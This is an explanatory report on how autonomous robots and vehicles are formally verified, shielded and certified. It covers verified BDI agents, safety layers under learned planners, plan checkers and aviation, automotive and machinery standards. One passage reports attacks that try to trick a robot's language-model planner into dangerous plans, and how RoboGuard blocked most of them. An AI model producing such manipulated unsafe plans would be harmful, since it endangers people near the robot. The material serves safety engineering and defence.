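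AJPF can then check the agent as before, but the belief may be wrong. If the network misses one person in 1,000 and the robot meets 200 people a day, the robot will miss someone about every five days, even though its agent obeys every rule.

The traffic-sign classifiers show how hard it would be to close this gap with a second proof. α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 robustness properties, and for 36 it found a slightly altered image that changed the classifier's answer. An attacker would have to choose those alterations carefully, so they don't show how often dirt or rain would have the same effect, and engineers have to measure that on real roads.

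This design limits what the robot can do, because the agent can act only on beliefs that a programmer has put on its list. A nurse can't tell the robot to keep away from wet paint unless the list includes wet paint. Fisher gives no measurements in the talk of how much ability is lost. The loss may be negligible for a robot that carries medicine along fixed routes, and much larger for one meant to help with whatever people ask.

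### A verified layer under a learned planner

Another way to keep the learned model is to have it propose movements that a smaller component accepts, changes or rejects. Fisher told Muehlhauser that such a "governor" can itself count as an agent making high-level decisions about what to permit and what to block.

Corsi and colleagues built a version called FEARL. A large model condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network takes those numbers and the readings of a safety sensor, such as 11 distances from a laser scanner, and picks the robot's next movement. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so a tool can analyse it.

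Corsi and colleagues require each safety rule to hold for every possible list of numbers from the large model. The small network must not choose a forbidden movement, such as driving forward when the scanner shows something close ahead, even if the large model misreads the scene. For an indoor robot using a vision-language-action model, the tool certified 91.2 per cent of the inputs in about 45 minutes but couldn't certify the rest. For those, a separate program called a shield checks each movement and replaces unsafe ones.

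The certificate is also weaker than the proofs that AJPF produces. The tool samples the inputs, and Corsi and colleagues set it to be 99.99 per cent sure that no more than 0.5 per cent of the certified region is really unsafe. They prove that the share of steps on which the robot breaks a rule is then at most

ρ × d × μ

where ρ is that 0.5 per cent, μ is the certified share of inputs, and d measures how concentrated the robot's experience is. If the robot met all inputs equally often, d would be 1 and the limit would be about 0.46 per cent of steps. If it met its commonest inputs 100 times as often as that, the limit would be 46 per cent, which is no use to anybody. A robot in a corridor gets similar scanner readings over and over again, so a large d is likely. The practical case for FEARL therefore rests more on its trials than on this formula.

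In simulation, the shield removed every violation, at a price:

| Simulated robot | Violations, without → with shield | Tasks completed, without → with shield | Completed tasks lost per violation avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, purpose-built model | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.4 |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 4.4 |
| Outdoor, walking robot | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.5 |

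The two small losses could easily be chance, since each figure comes from a few hundred runs at most, but the loss of 12 percentage points probably isn't. The shield replaced only 1.13 per cent of that robot's movements, so a few interventions can apparently make a robot fail its task. Corsi and colleagues warn that a shield's replacement movement, though safe, may be a poor choice for the task.

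In further tests indoors, a real robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8 per cent) without it. It completed 61.1 per cent of its tasks either way. The difference in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance, but 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent.

Adding a safety layer doesn't always reduce the number of tasks a robot completes. *VLSA* (2025) describes AEGIS, which changes a vision-language-action model's movement only when it would be unsafe, and then by as little as possible. In cluttered scenes, the robot avoided more collisions with AEGIS and completed more tasks, because a robot that hits things often gets stuck. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) improved on both results by guiding the robot back towards its task after each detour,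 since a robot that avoids an obstacle may still fail to resume its task.

All these layers depend on what the sensors detect. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) tested a barrier-function filter on a four-legged robot that follows natural-language instructions. The filter reduced the collision rate from 0.67 to 0.20 on simple tasks and from 0.91 to 0.08 on complex ones. Most of the remaining collisions involved thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and objects in the scanner's blind spots. None of these were in the robot's map, so the filter couldn't certify the robot's distance from them.

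### Plans checked before the robot moves

When a language model writes a plan as a list of actions, a program can check the list before the robot starts. In the check described in *SafeInferCom* (2026), the plan a₁, …, a_T takes the robot through predicted states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The plan is valid if the robot can carry out each action in the state where it comes up, no state breaks a safety rule, and the last state achieves the goal.

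Checking one plan is far easier than checking every choice a decision-maker could make, but it proves less. Engineers know before the robot goes into service what a verified BDI agent will choose in each situation. With a language model, they know only that the checker will reject a bad plan, not that the model will produce a good one.

Plans often leave details open, which also need checking. "Go to the pharmacy" might allow three routes, one of them through an isolation ward. *GARV* (2026) checks every route a plan permits and returns either a certificate or a route that breaks a rule. If the robot can be restricted to particular routes, GARV also searches for the most efficient safe way to carry out the same actions.

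The best measurement of how much such checks help comes from deliberate attacks on a robot protected by RoboGuard, reported in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). In RoboGuard, a trusted language model turns general safety rules into temporal-logic formulas for the current scene, and another program then changes the robot's plan to satisfy them. When attackers tried to trick the robot's planner into making dangerous plans, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92 per cent to below 3 per cent.

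That is a large improvement, but a language model still writes the formulas and may write the wrong ones. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a formally valid plan can miss what the user meant by safe, for example when the formula triggers a rule under different conditions than the user intended. The guarantee in *SafeInferCom* likewise excludes errors in translating the task, omissions from the model, and failures of perception or movement.

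A valid plan can also go out of date. If a ward closes for isolation two minutes after the check, the proof was correct, but the robot will still drive in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, suggests shorter plans and a new check at each step. *EvoPlan* (2026) does this in simulation and on a real wheeled robot. Just before the robot makes each movement, it checks the movement against limits on speed, clearance and distance from people. If the movement fails, the robot keeps what it has achieved and asks for a new plan.

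Nobody has measured the drawbacks of these checks as clearly as their benefits. *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions a study of software agents in which blocking unsafe actions also kept the agents from completing tasks. The RoboGuard figures concern attacks, so they don't show how many harmless requests a hospital robot would refuse.

### What a verifiable robot gives up

The FEARL results are a good reason to require a verifiable part in any robot that could injure people. FEARL kept a large learned model, and the shield barely reduced performance in two of three simulated settings. Even in the worst setting, a hospital might accept four or five failed deliveries for each collision avoided. The rules are simple enough for a regulator to read. A company probably shouldn't sell a robot if it can't say which movements the robot must never make near a person.

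The certificate for the small network also still holds when the large model changes, because it covers every list of numbers that the large model could send. A company that replaces its language model every month doesn't need to repeat that analysis. A driving record such as Waymo's, by contrast, becomes weaker evidence with each new version of the software.

But a rule about scanner distances covers only one kind of harm. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup that a robot shouldn't put down near the edge of a table. Avoiding this takes some understanding of cups, tables and the people around them, which is why designers use a large model. A designer could forbid the robot to handle glass, which would be sensible for some jobs but would make a robot meant to clear tables in a ward of little use.

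A robot like that makes most of its important decisions in the part that nobody can verify, so the only way to find out how good they are is to test them. Testing the large model alone isn't enough, because the shield changes what the robot does, as the fall from 80 to 68 per cent shows. When the company installs its new language model, the proof about scanner distances still holds, but someone has to test where the robot puts the glasses it is handed.

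## What certification bodies accept as evidence

A company that has proved some properties of its robot and tested others still has to convince outsiders. They judge the evidence against laws and standards, most of which predate robots that make important decisions for themselves.

### How evidence reaches a regulator

Fisher and colleagues distinguish regulations, which are the rules, policies and laws that an authority sets, from standards, which are documents explaining how to show compliance. Panels of experts usually write the standards. An engineer applying for certification works mostly with the standard, because meeting it is the normal way to satisfy the regulation.

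Fisher and colleagues found that regulators never use many of the standards that exist, and that most standards contain little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty. At the time, ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, had nearly 900 standards for the car industry alone. Before a checking tool can use a written standard, somebody has to turn each requirement into a formula, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster did with the head-on rule, and a reviewer has to agree that the formula means the same thing as the requirement.

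*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2020) describes how the US Navy's Naval Air Systems Command clears an aircraft to fly. Specialists review the evidence in their own technical areas, and this evidence can be anything from an expert's opinion to a detailed engineering analysis. Officials combine these reviews into a clearance for the whole aircraft and decide how much risk to accept. A proof that the decision-making is correct would be one item among many, so officials could refuse the clearance because of the landing gear even if the software specialist fully accepted the proof.

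A safety case organises such evidence. It starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this robot is acceptably safe to deliver medicine on these wards", and breaks it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. For the hospital robot, AJPF's result would support a claim about the program's choices, and trials with the scanner would have to support a claim about the program's beliefs. A reviewer who finds no evidence for the claim about beliefs should reject the case, however good the proof is.

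### What a proof can replace in an aircraft

The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in late 2011. Engineers write requirements for the aircraft system, refine them into high-level and then low-level requirements for the software, write the source code, and compile it into the program that the aircraft's computer runs. They have to check the result of each step against the previous one. The previous version of the standard, DO-178B, set 66 objectives for the most critical software, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides.

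Under DO-178B, engineers checked requirements and source code by review and analysis, and the compiled program by testing it. An applicant who wanted to use a proof instead had to persuade the authority that this was an acceptable alternative. Aviation applicants still don't have to use proof, but under DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C, they can get credit for a proof without justifying it as an alternative method, as NASA notes.

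Moy and Ledinot (2013) explain in *Testing or Formal Verification* that the supplement lets engineers use a proof in place of tests of the program's normal behaviour and its response to abnormal inputs, at both levels of requirement. For some requirements, a proof is better evidence than tests. Brown, Delseny and colleagues (2010) point out in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that a finite set of tests generally cannot verify a requirement containing "always" or "never".

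Replacing tests creates a difficulty, because testers also have to measure how much of the code their tests have run. Code that no test reaches may mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there. A proof doesn't run the code, so there is nothing to measure. DO-333 has four other checks instead:

- **Coverage.** The engineers have proved each requirement for every case and justified every assumption behind the proof.
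- **Completeness.** The requirements give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output.
- **Data flow.** No output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on.
- **Extraneous code.** Reviewers have looked for code that serves no requirement.

The completeness check would catch some of the omissions that worry critics of proof. If a delivery robot's engineers never wrote a requirement about its lifting arm, the check would flag the command to raise the arm as an output without conditions, and somebody would have to supply them. The check wouldn't show that those conditions were safe. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement.

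### The tests that remain

Brown and colleagues, members of the group that drafted the supplement, wrote in 2010 that testing of the compiled program "will always remain mandatory" and would be the main way of verifying it. Proof could replace tests for some of the program's properties, such as its maximum running time or maximum memory use for temporary data.

One reason is that engineers usually prove things about source code, but the aircraft runs compiled code, so they have to show that compiling the program preserves what they proved. The other reason is that testing the software on its hardware can reveal problems with timing or with the equipment that no analysis of the source code would. Moy and Ledinot list such tests among the activities that DO-178C still requires.

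Tests can also support a proof. In SPIDER, a joint project with the FAA to build a fault-tolerant aircraft computer, NASA used formal verification to guarantee that the design recovers from ordinary faults. Engineers then used laboratory tests to confirm the assumptions behind the proof. The proof didn't guarantee recovery from a disturbance that upset the whole computer at once.

An applicant using DO-333 generally has to show that the tool that produced the proof is dependable. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that this process, called qualification, is generally required for any software tool that creates certification evidence. DO-330, a companion document, describes how to do it and defines five levels of qualification. The strictest are for tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software, such as a code generator. A model checker can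 only miss an error, so it usually falls in the lowest level, or the one above if the applicant uses its results to drop some other check on highly critical software.

At the lowest level, the applicant writes down what the tool must do in its intended use and shows, largely by testing, that it does it. An engineer who replaces tests of a program with a proof may end up testing the prover instead. But one well-tested prover can check hundreds of programs, and a fault in the prover does harm only if one of those programs has a fault that the prover then misses.

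Formal tools had rarely gone through this qualification process, so NASA commissioned studies of whether it was feasible, including a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2. Anyone seeking certification credit for AJPF's results on the unmanned aircraft's agent would have to put AJPF through a similar process.

### Airbus and Dassault

Airbus began moving proof tools from research into its software teams in 2001. Its engineers write each low-level requirement as a contract for one function. For example, if the sensor reading is between two limits, the function's output must equal the result of a certain formula. A theorem prover then tries to show that the code meets the contract. Airbus calls this unit proof, after the unit tests it replaced for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M aircraft. Because DO-178B was still in force, the company had to agree the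 method with the certification authorities.

Airbus kept its integration tests because the high-level requirements were in ordinary language, so nobody could prove the program against them, and because the tests also covered timing and hardware. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof still reduced the total effort, mainly because engineers could easily rerun the proofs when the software changed. By 2018 Airbus had tools that could turn the same formal design into either a contract to prove or a set of partly automatic unit tests.

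Dassault Aviation's engineers experimented with proof on the flight control software of Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines of code. They tried to prove that abnormal inputs could not break any of a few hundred assumptions in the program, most of them simple limits on a value. One automatic tool proved about 85 per cent of these, and theorem provers handled the rest. Setting up the analysis took an expert about a month. The team could then rerun it for each release, saving about a month of manual checking each time. Ten releases would take roughly one month's work instead of ten, as long as the algorithms didn't change much.

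These are good precedents for proof, but they don't concern the kind of program Fisher has in mind. The Dassault software controls an aircraft's movement, so it belongs to the control layer, where Fisher claims no certainty. The proofs don't contradict him, because they cover the code's calculations, not how the aircraft moves. A Rockwell Collins report for NASA comes closer to decision-making. It applied model checking, among other methods, to a flight guidance system, part of which selects the aircraft's flight mode. The report was an illustration, not a complete certification.

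Proof may also add less to aviation safety than its supporters hope. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that since DO-178B came out in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to meet its requirements. They added that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit that pattern. Flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The software was working as designed, so a proof that the code met its requirements would have succeeded.

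### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C relies on engineers tracing every piece of code to a requirement. They can't do this for a trained network, because no requirement determines whether one of its parameters should be 0.31 or 0.32.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the FAA in developing a replacement. Its March 2024 concept paper describes "learning assurance", in which applicants justify their training data and training process, show that the network performs well on new data, and then verify it again on the hardware that will run it. The paper covers networks that assist people or work in a team with them, but not networks that take over a pilot's decisions without supervision. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, also for learned systems, and planned a second proposal to apply them to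 particular parts of the industry.

EASA treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a neural network's output is stable when its input changes slightly, but it doesn't require applicants to use them. It studied these methods with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in 2023. A stable output can still be wrong, so a proof of stability could meet only one of many objectives.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning afterwards, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. It describes what the agency intends to do, so an applicant can't get an aircraft approved by following it.

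### Driverless cars

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which each country has to write into its own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, will let authorities approve a type of vehicle under common rules.

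Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the article appeared, which was too early for this regulation.

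The rules combine several kinds of evidence:

- An auditor examines the manufacturer's safety management system, which has to cover the car's whole life from design onwards.
- The manufacturer tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that its test environments, including the simulators, are credible.
- The manufacturer submits a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
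- Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer monitors how they perform and reports the results, and each car records data relevant to safety.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

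The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that, under the draft global regulation, authorities would assess whether each test environment is suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Another law firm, Shoosmiths, concludes in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single validation method is enough.

The European Union has had its own rules since 2022 and last amended them in March 2026. They cover automated vehicles that drive within a set area or on a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) states that automated driving systems are too complex for tests alone to be sufficient. As well as testing the system, manufacturers have to document that it is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios and throughout its life. The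 scenarios include ordinary traffic, rare and critical situations, and failures of the vehicle's own parts.

The European definition of unreasonable risk makes it hard for a proof to provide much of the evidence for approval. A risk is unreasonable if it is greater than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Showing that a car meets this standard requires comparing how often things go wrong, and no proof about a decision-maker gives a crash rate. Road tests have the statistical limits that Kalra and Paddock calculated, so authorities have good reason to keep collecting evidence after approval.

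Proof isn't among the three methods of validation in the UN rules. A manufacturer could still include a proof in its safety case, and the European documentation form has room for any method it used. ISO 26262, an industry standard for faults in car electronics, encourages proof more. Its 2018 edition recommends formal verification of individual pieces of software at the two highest of its four risk levels, though this isn't its strongest grade of recommendation.

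Manufacturers in the United States don't need this kind of government approval before they sell a car. NHTSA, the country's road safety agency, explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country in the treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting the global regulation, and to explain why in writing if it can't. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving in July and is accepting public comments until July 2027.

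### Robots on the ground

ISO revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025 and added much of a 2016 specification on robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. Under both standards, the maker first lists the ways the robot could hurt somebody, then adds protective measures such as speed limits and emergency stops, and verifies those measures by inspection, measurement and practical tests.

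Neither standard requires a proof about the robot's decisions. Proof has a clearer place in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, from which many industries have derived their own. It grades these functions on four levels. It recommends formal proof for verifying software at the second and third levels, and highly recommends it at the fourth. The standard covers functions such as emergency stops, so it encourages proof for the simple, separate backup, which is also where proof is most valuable by Littlewood and Rushby's argument.

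In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation is due to replace the existing directive on 20 January 2027. Makers will still be able to assess most machines themselves, but an independent body will have to assess any safety component or built-in system that performs a safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A BDI agent with fixed plans doesn't learn, so a maker that used one and kept machine learning out of the robot's safety functions would avoid this requirement. This gives makers a commercial reason to build robots the way Fisher recommends, although the regulation doesn't mention proof.

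The regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. This requirement is very well suited to proof, because a small verified layer that blocks any command to leave the permitted space could satisfy much of it, if the robot's estimate of its own position is right.

| Field | Main texts | Status of proof |
|---|---|---|
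| Conventional aircraft software | DO-178C and DO-333 | Accepted in place of many tests |
| Machine learning in aircraft | EASA's 2024 concept paper | One optional method |
| Automated driving | UN and EU rules | Not a named method; could support a safety case |
| Software in car electronics | ISO 26262 | Recommended at the two highest risk levels |
| Industrial and personal care robots | ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | Not required |
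| Electronic safety functions | IEC 61508 | Recommended, strongly at the highest level |
| Machinery in the EU | Machinery Regulation | Unmentioned |

### Who certifies the pilot's judgement?

When Naval Air Systems Command certifies an aircraft as safe, it certifies that a qualified pilot can safely fly the aircraft's missions. Someone else has to judge whether the pilot is qualified. According to Costello and Xu, a Navy helicopter pilot must complete a training syllabus, build up flying experience and pass an oral examination to become an aircraft commander. The final step is subjective, because the commanding officer has to trust the candidate's judgement when things go wrong.

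Existing unmanned aircraft still depend on people. The Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter, but an operator remains responsible for it. If it loses contact, it flies to a point the operator chose beforehand and lands there without assessing the site.

An autonomous aircraft has no pilot for the commanding officer to trust, so the proof about intentions that Fisher, Dennis and Webster recommend would have to replace that trust. The Navy's process supports their view that certification assumes a pilot's good intentions, because approving the aircraft doesn't include approving its pilot's decisions. But to meet the Navy's standard, an autonomous decision-maker would also have to fly, as human candidates do.

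### Three layers of regulation

Fisher and colleagues propose that regulators divide an autonomous system into three layers and treat each one differently:

- **Reactions.** This layer handles fast, low-level responses, such as an autopilot keeping an aircraft level. Existing standards already deal with much of it, and engineers can analyse, test and monitor it.
- **Rules.** This layer follows specific written rules, such as the Rules of the Air. Regulators already have the rules for human operators and would need to make them precise. Engineers could then formally verify that the system's choices obey them.
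- **Principles.** This layer decides what to do when the rules conflict or don't fit the situation. Regulators would have to state the principles and their order of priority, and engineers would verify that the system's reasoning respects them.

The reactions layer is roughly the control layer, and the other two divide the decision-maker's work. Fisher and colleagues separate those two because a good decision sometimes breaks a rule. A car should usually keep to its side of the road, but it may have to cross over briefly to avoid a crash.

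A regulator judging such a case has to find out why the system acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has a false belief about the limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. Their speed records could be identical, but a BDI agent's stored beliefs would show the difference.

The principles are also the hardest part to write down. When Fisher and colleagues were writing, German law didn't allow a driver to exceed the speed limit even to save a life, on the grounds that speeding could endanger someone else. A car whose principles put saving a life above obeying speed limits might therefore be acceptable in one country and illegal in another. Fisher and colleagues leave the question of what makes a decision good to others, which is reasonable for computer scientists, but nobody can verify the principles layer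 until that question is answered.

The proposal would at least help regulators see which rules they lack, and they could keep their existing standards for reactions while they work on the rest. But the three layers could each pass their own assessment and still work badly together, which is the problem Leveson identified in systems built from reliable parts. Somebody would therefore have to assess the complete system too.

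The European Commission's regulation makes a similar division. It separates operational driving functions, which take milliseconds, from tactical ones such as choosing a lane, which take seconds. It leaves out strategic choices such as the destination. But approval covers the whole driving system, including its hardware, and the regulation doesn't assign proof to one kind of function and tests to another.

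### Certifying one decision at a time

Costello and Xu take a narrower approach. They pick one decision that the Navy normally leaves to a qualified pilot and try to produce evidence about it that the Navy's existing process could use, without asking regulators for a new framework.

The decision is where to land a large helicopter on unprepared ground, such as an open field or a gap between buildings. It was chosen because most work on certifying autonomy concerns clear rules, such as keeping a set distance from other aircraft, whereas choosing a landing site takes judgment. Such landings are also dangerous, and several naval crews had died in the previous 15 years after their pilots made poor decisions during them.

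Pilots follow a checklist called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. They practise it in 17 training events, with 36 hours of flying. Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders and followed junior pilots through their training. The researchers turned what they learned into requirements and then into a formal specification, and used a theorem prover called PVS to check that the specification was correct.

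They derived a protocol from the specification that limits the program's choices. The program may pick any landing spot within those limits, even one that nobody can predict. If it reaches a limit, it has to switch to predetermined behaviour. For instance, if the site is no longer clear, the helicopter abandons the landing and waits at a set point. The certifying officials learn which actions are ruled out, but not which of the remaining ones the helicopter will take.

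The constrained program could be a learned model, as could a robot planner with a verified layer under it. Officials could also approve one task and gain experience with it before approving another, such as avoiding power lines.

Costello and Xu's evidence is weaker than AJPF's in one respect. They analysed a high-level specification of the protocol, which software developers would use as a guideline for writing the real code. Someone would still have to show that the code follows the protocol, a step that AJPF makes unnecessary.

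Costello and Xu also acknowledge that their assumptions contain judgement calls. A specification can require the landing zone to be large enough and clear of obstacles, but it can't establish that the helicopter has correctly measured a field from 200 feet up, which is a good part of the pilot's skill. Four senior officers agreed that the protocol was an adequate model of a qualified commander's behaviour if the assumptions held. The same officers had helped to write the requirements, so their agreement shows that Costello and Xu understood the officers' requirements, but it isn't independent evidence that the helicopter would land safely. Costello and Xu call the protocol one of the first steps towards certification.

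### Keeping a safety case up to date

A company that has a proof accepted today may change its robot next month. Engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand, which is slow and invites mistakes. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, link the argument to the verification tools so that part of it updates itself. (An assurance case is a safety case in a broader sense, which can also cover qualities other than safety.)

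One example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It has to visit the points in order, keep out of forbidden zones and stop if its battery runs low. A safety program monitors the radiation level. Above one threshold the robot slows down, and above a higher one it halts until people retrieve it. In both cases it ignores its operator's instructions, so that nobody can override the safety program.

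Abeywickrama and colleagues verify a model of this robot with two tools. One checks whether the robot's functions behave correctly, and the other, PRISM, calculates how likely each outcome is. They wrote software that turns PRISM's properties and results into a diagram of claims and evidence and redraws it whenever the properties or results change. Engineers still have to link the other tool's results by hand.

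The diagram can also contain claims that nobody can settle before the robot goes into service. Engineers mark such a claim as needing later evidence and attach a monitor to it. If the robot violates the claim's assumption, or the confidence score for the claim drops below a set value such as 0.95, the claim reopens and somebody has to review it. Many proofs rest on assumptions that can become false without anyone noticing, and monitoring would address this weakness. So far Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before the robot enters service.

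Automatic updating keeps the argument consistent with the model, but it doesn't check whether the robot behaves like the model or whether the requirements are sensible. Suppose the nuclear robot drives into a spot with very high radiation. According to the model, it should halt there, and a tool could prove that it always does. The robot would then stay in the most radioactive place it had found until somebody retrieved it. A reviewer has to consider whether this is safer than backing out, which depends on the store, the robot's electronics and the people who would have to go in.

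### Is proof alone ever enough?

None of these authorities accepts a proof about a robot's decision-making as a substitute for testing the complete system. Aviation comes closest, since DO-333 lets a proof replace whole categories of tests. But this applies only to software and its requirements, and DO-333 still requires tests of the compiled program.

One of their reasons for requiring tests is weaker now than it was in 2010. Proving things about compiled code was hard then, so engineers needed tests to catch errors introduced in compiling. In 2026 Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved properties of a small operating system from its compiled bytes. Engineers still need tests just as much to check the hardware and the proof's assumptions, which for a robot extend to its sensors, its motors and the people around it.

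Road regulators give a different kind of reason. They think automated driving is too complex for any one kind of evidence to be enough. They apply this to tests as well, so their position doesn't support relying on trials alone. Nor have they considered proof of decision-making and found it inadequate.

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer seeking approval for a driverless car must test it on a track and on real roads, but doesn't have to prove anything about the car's decisions.
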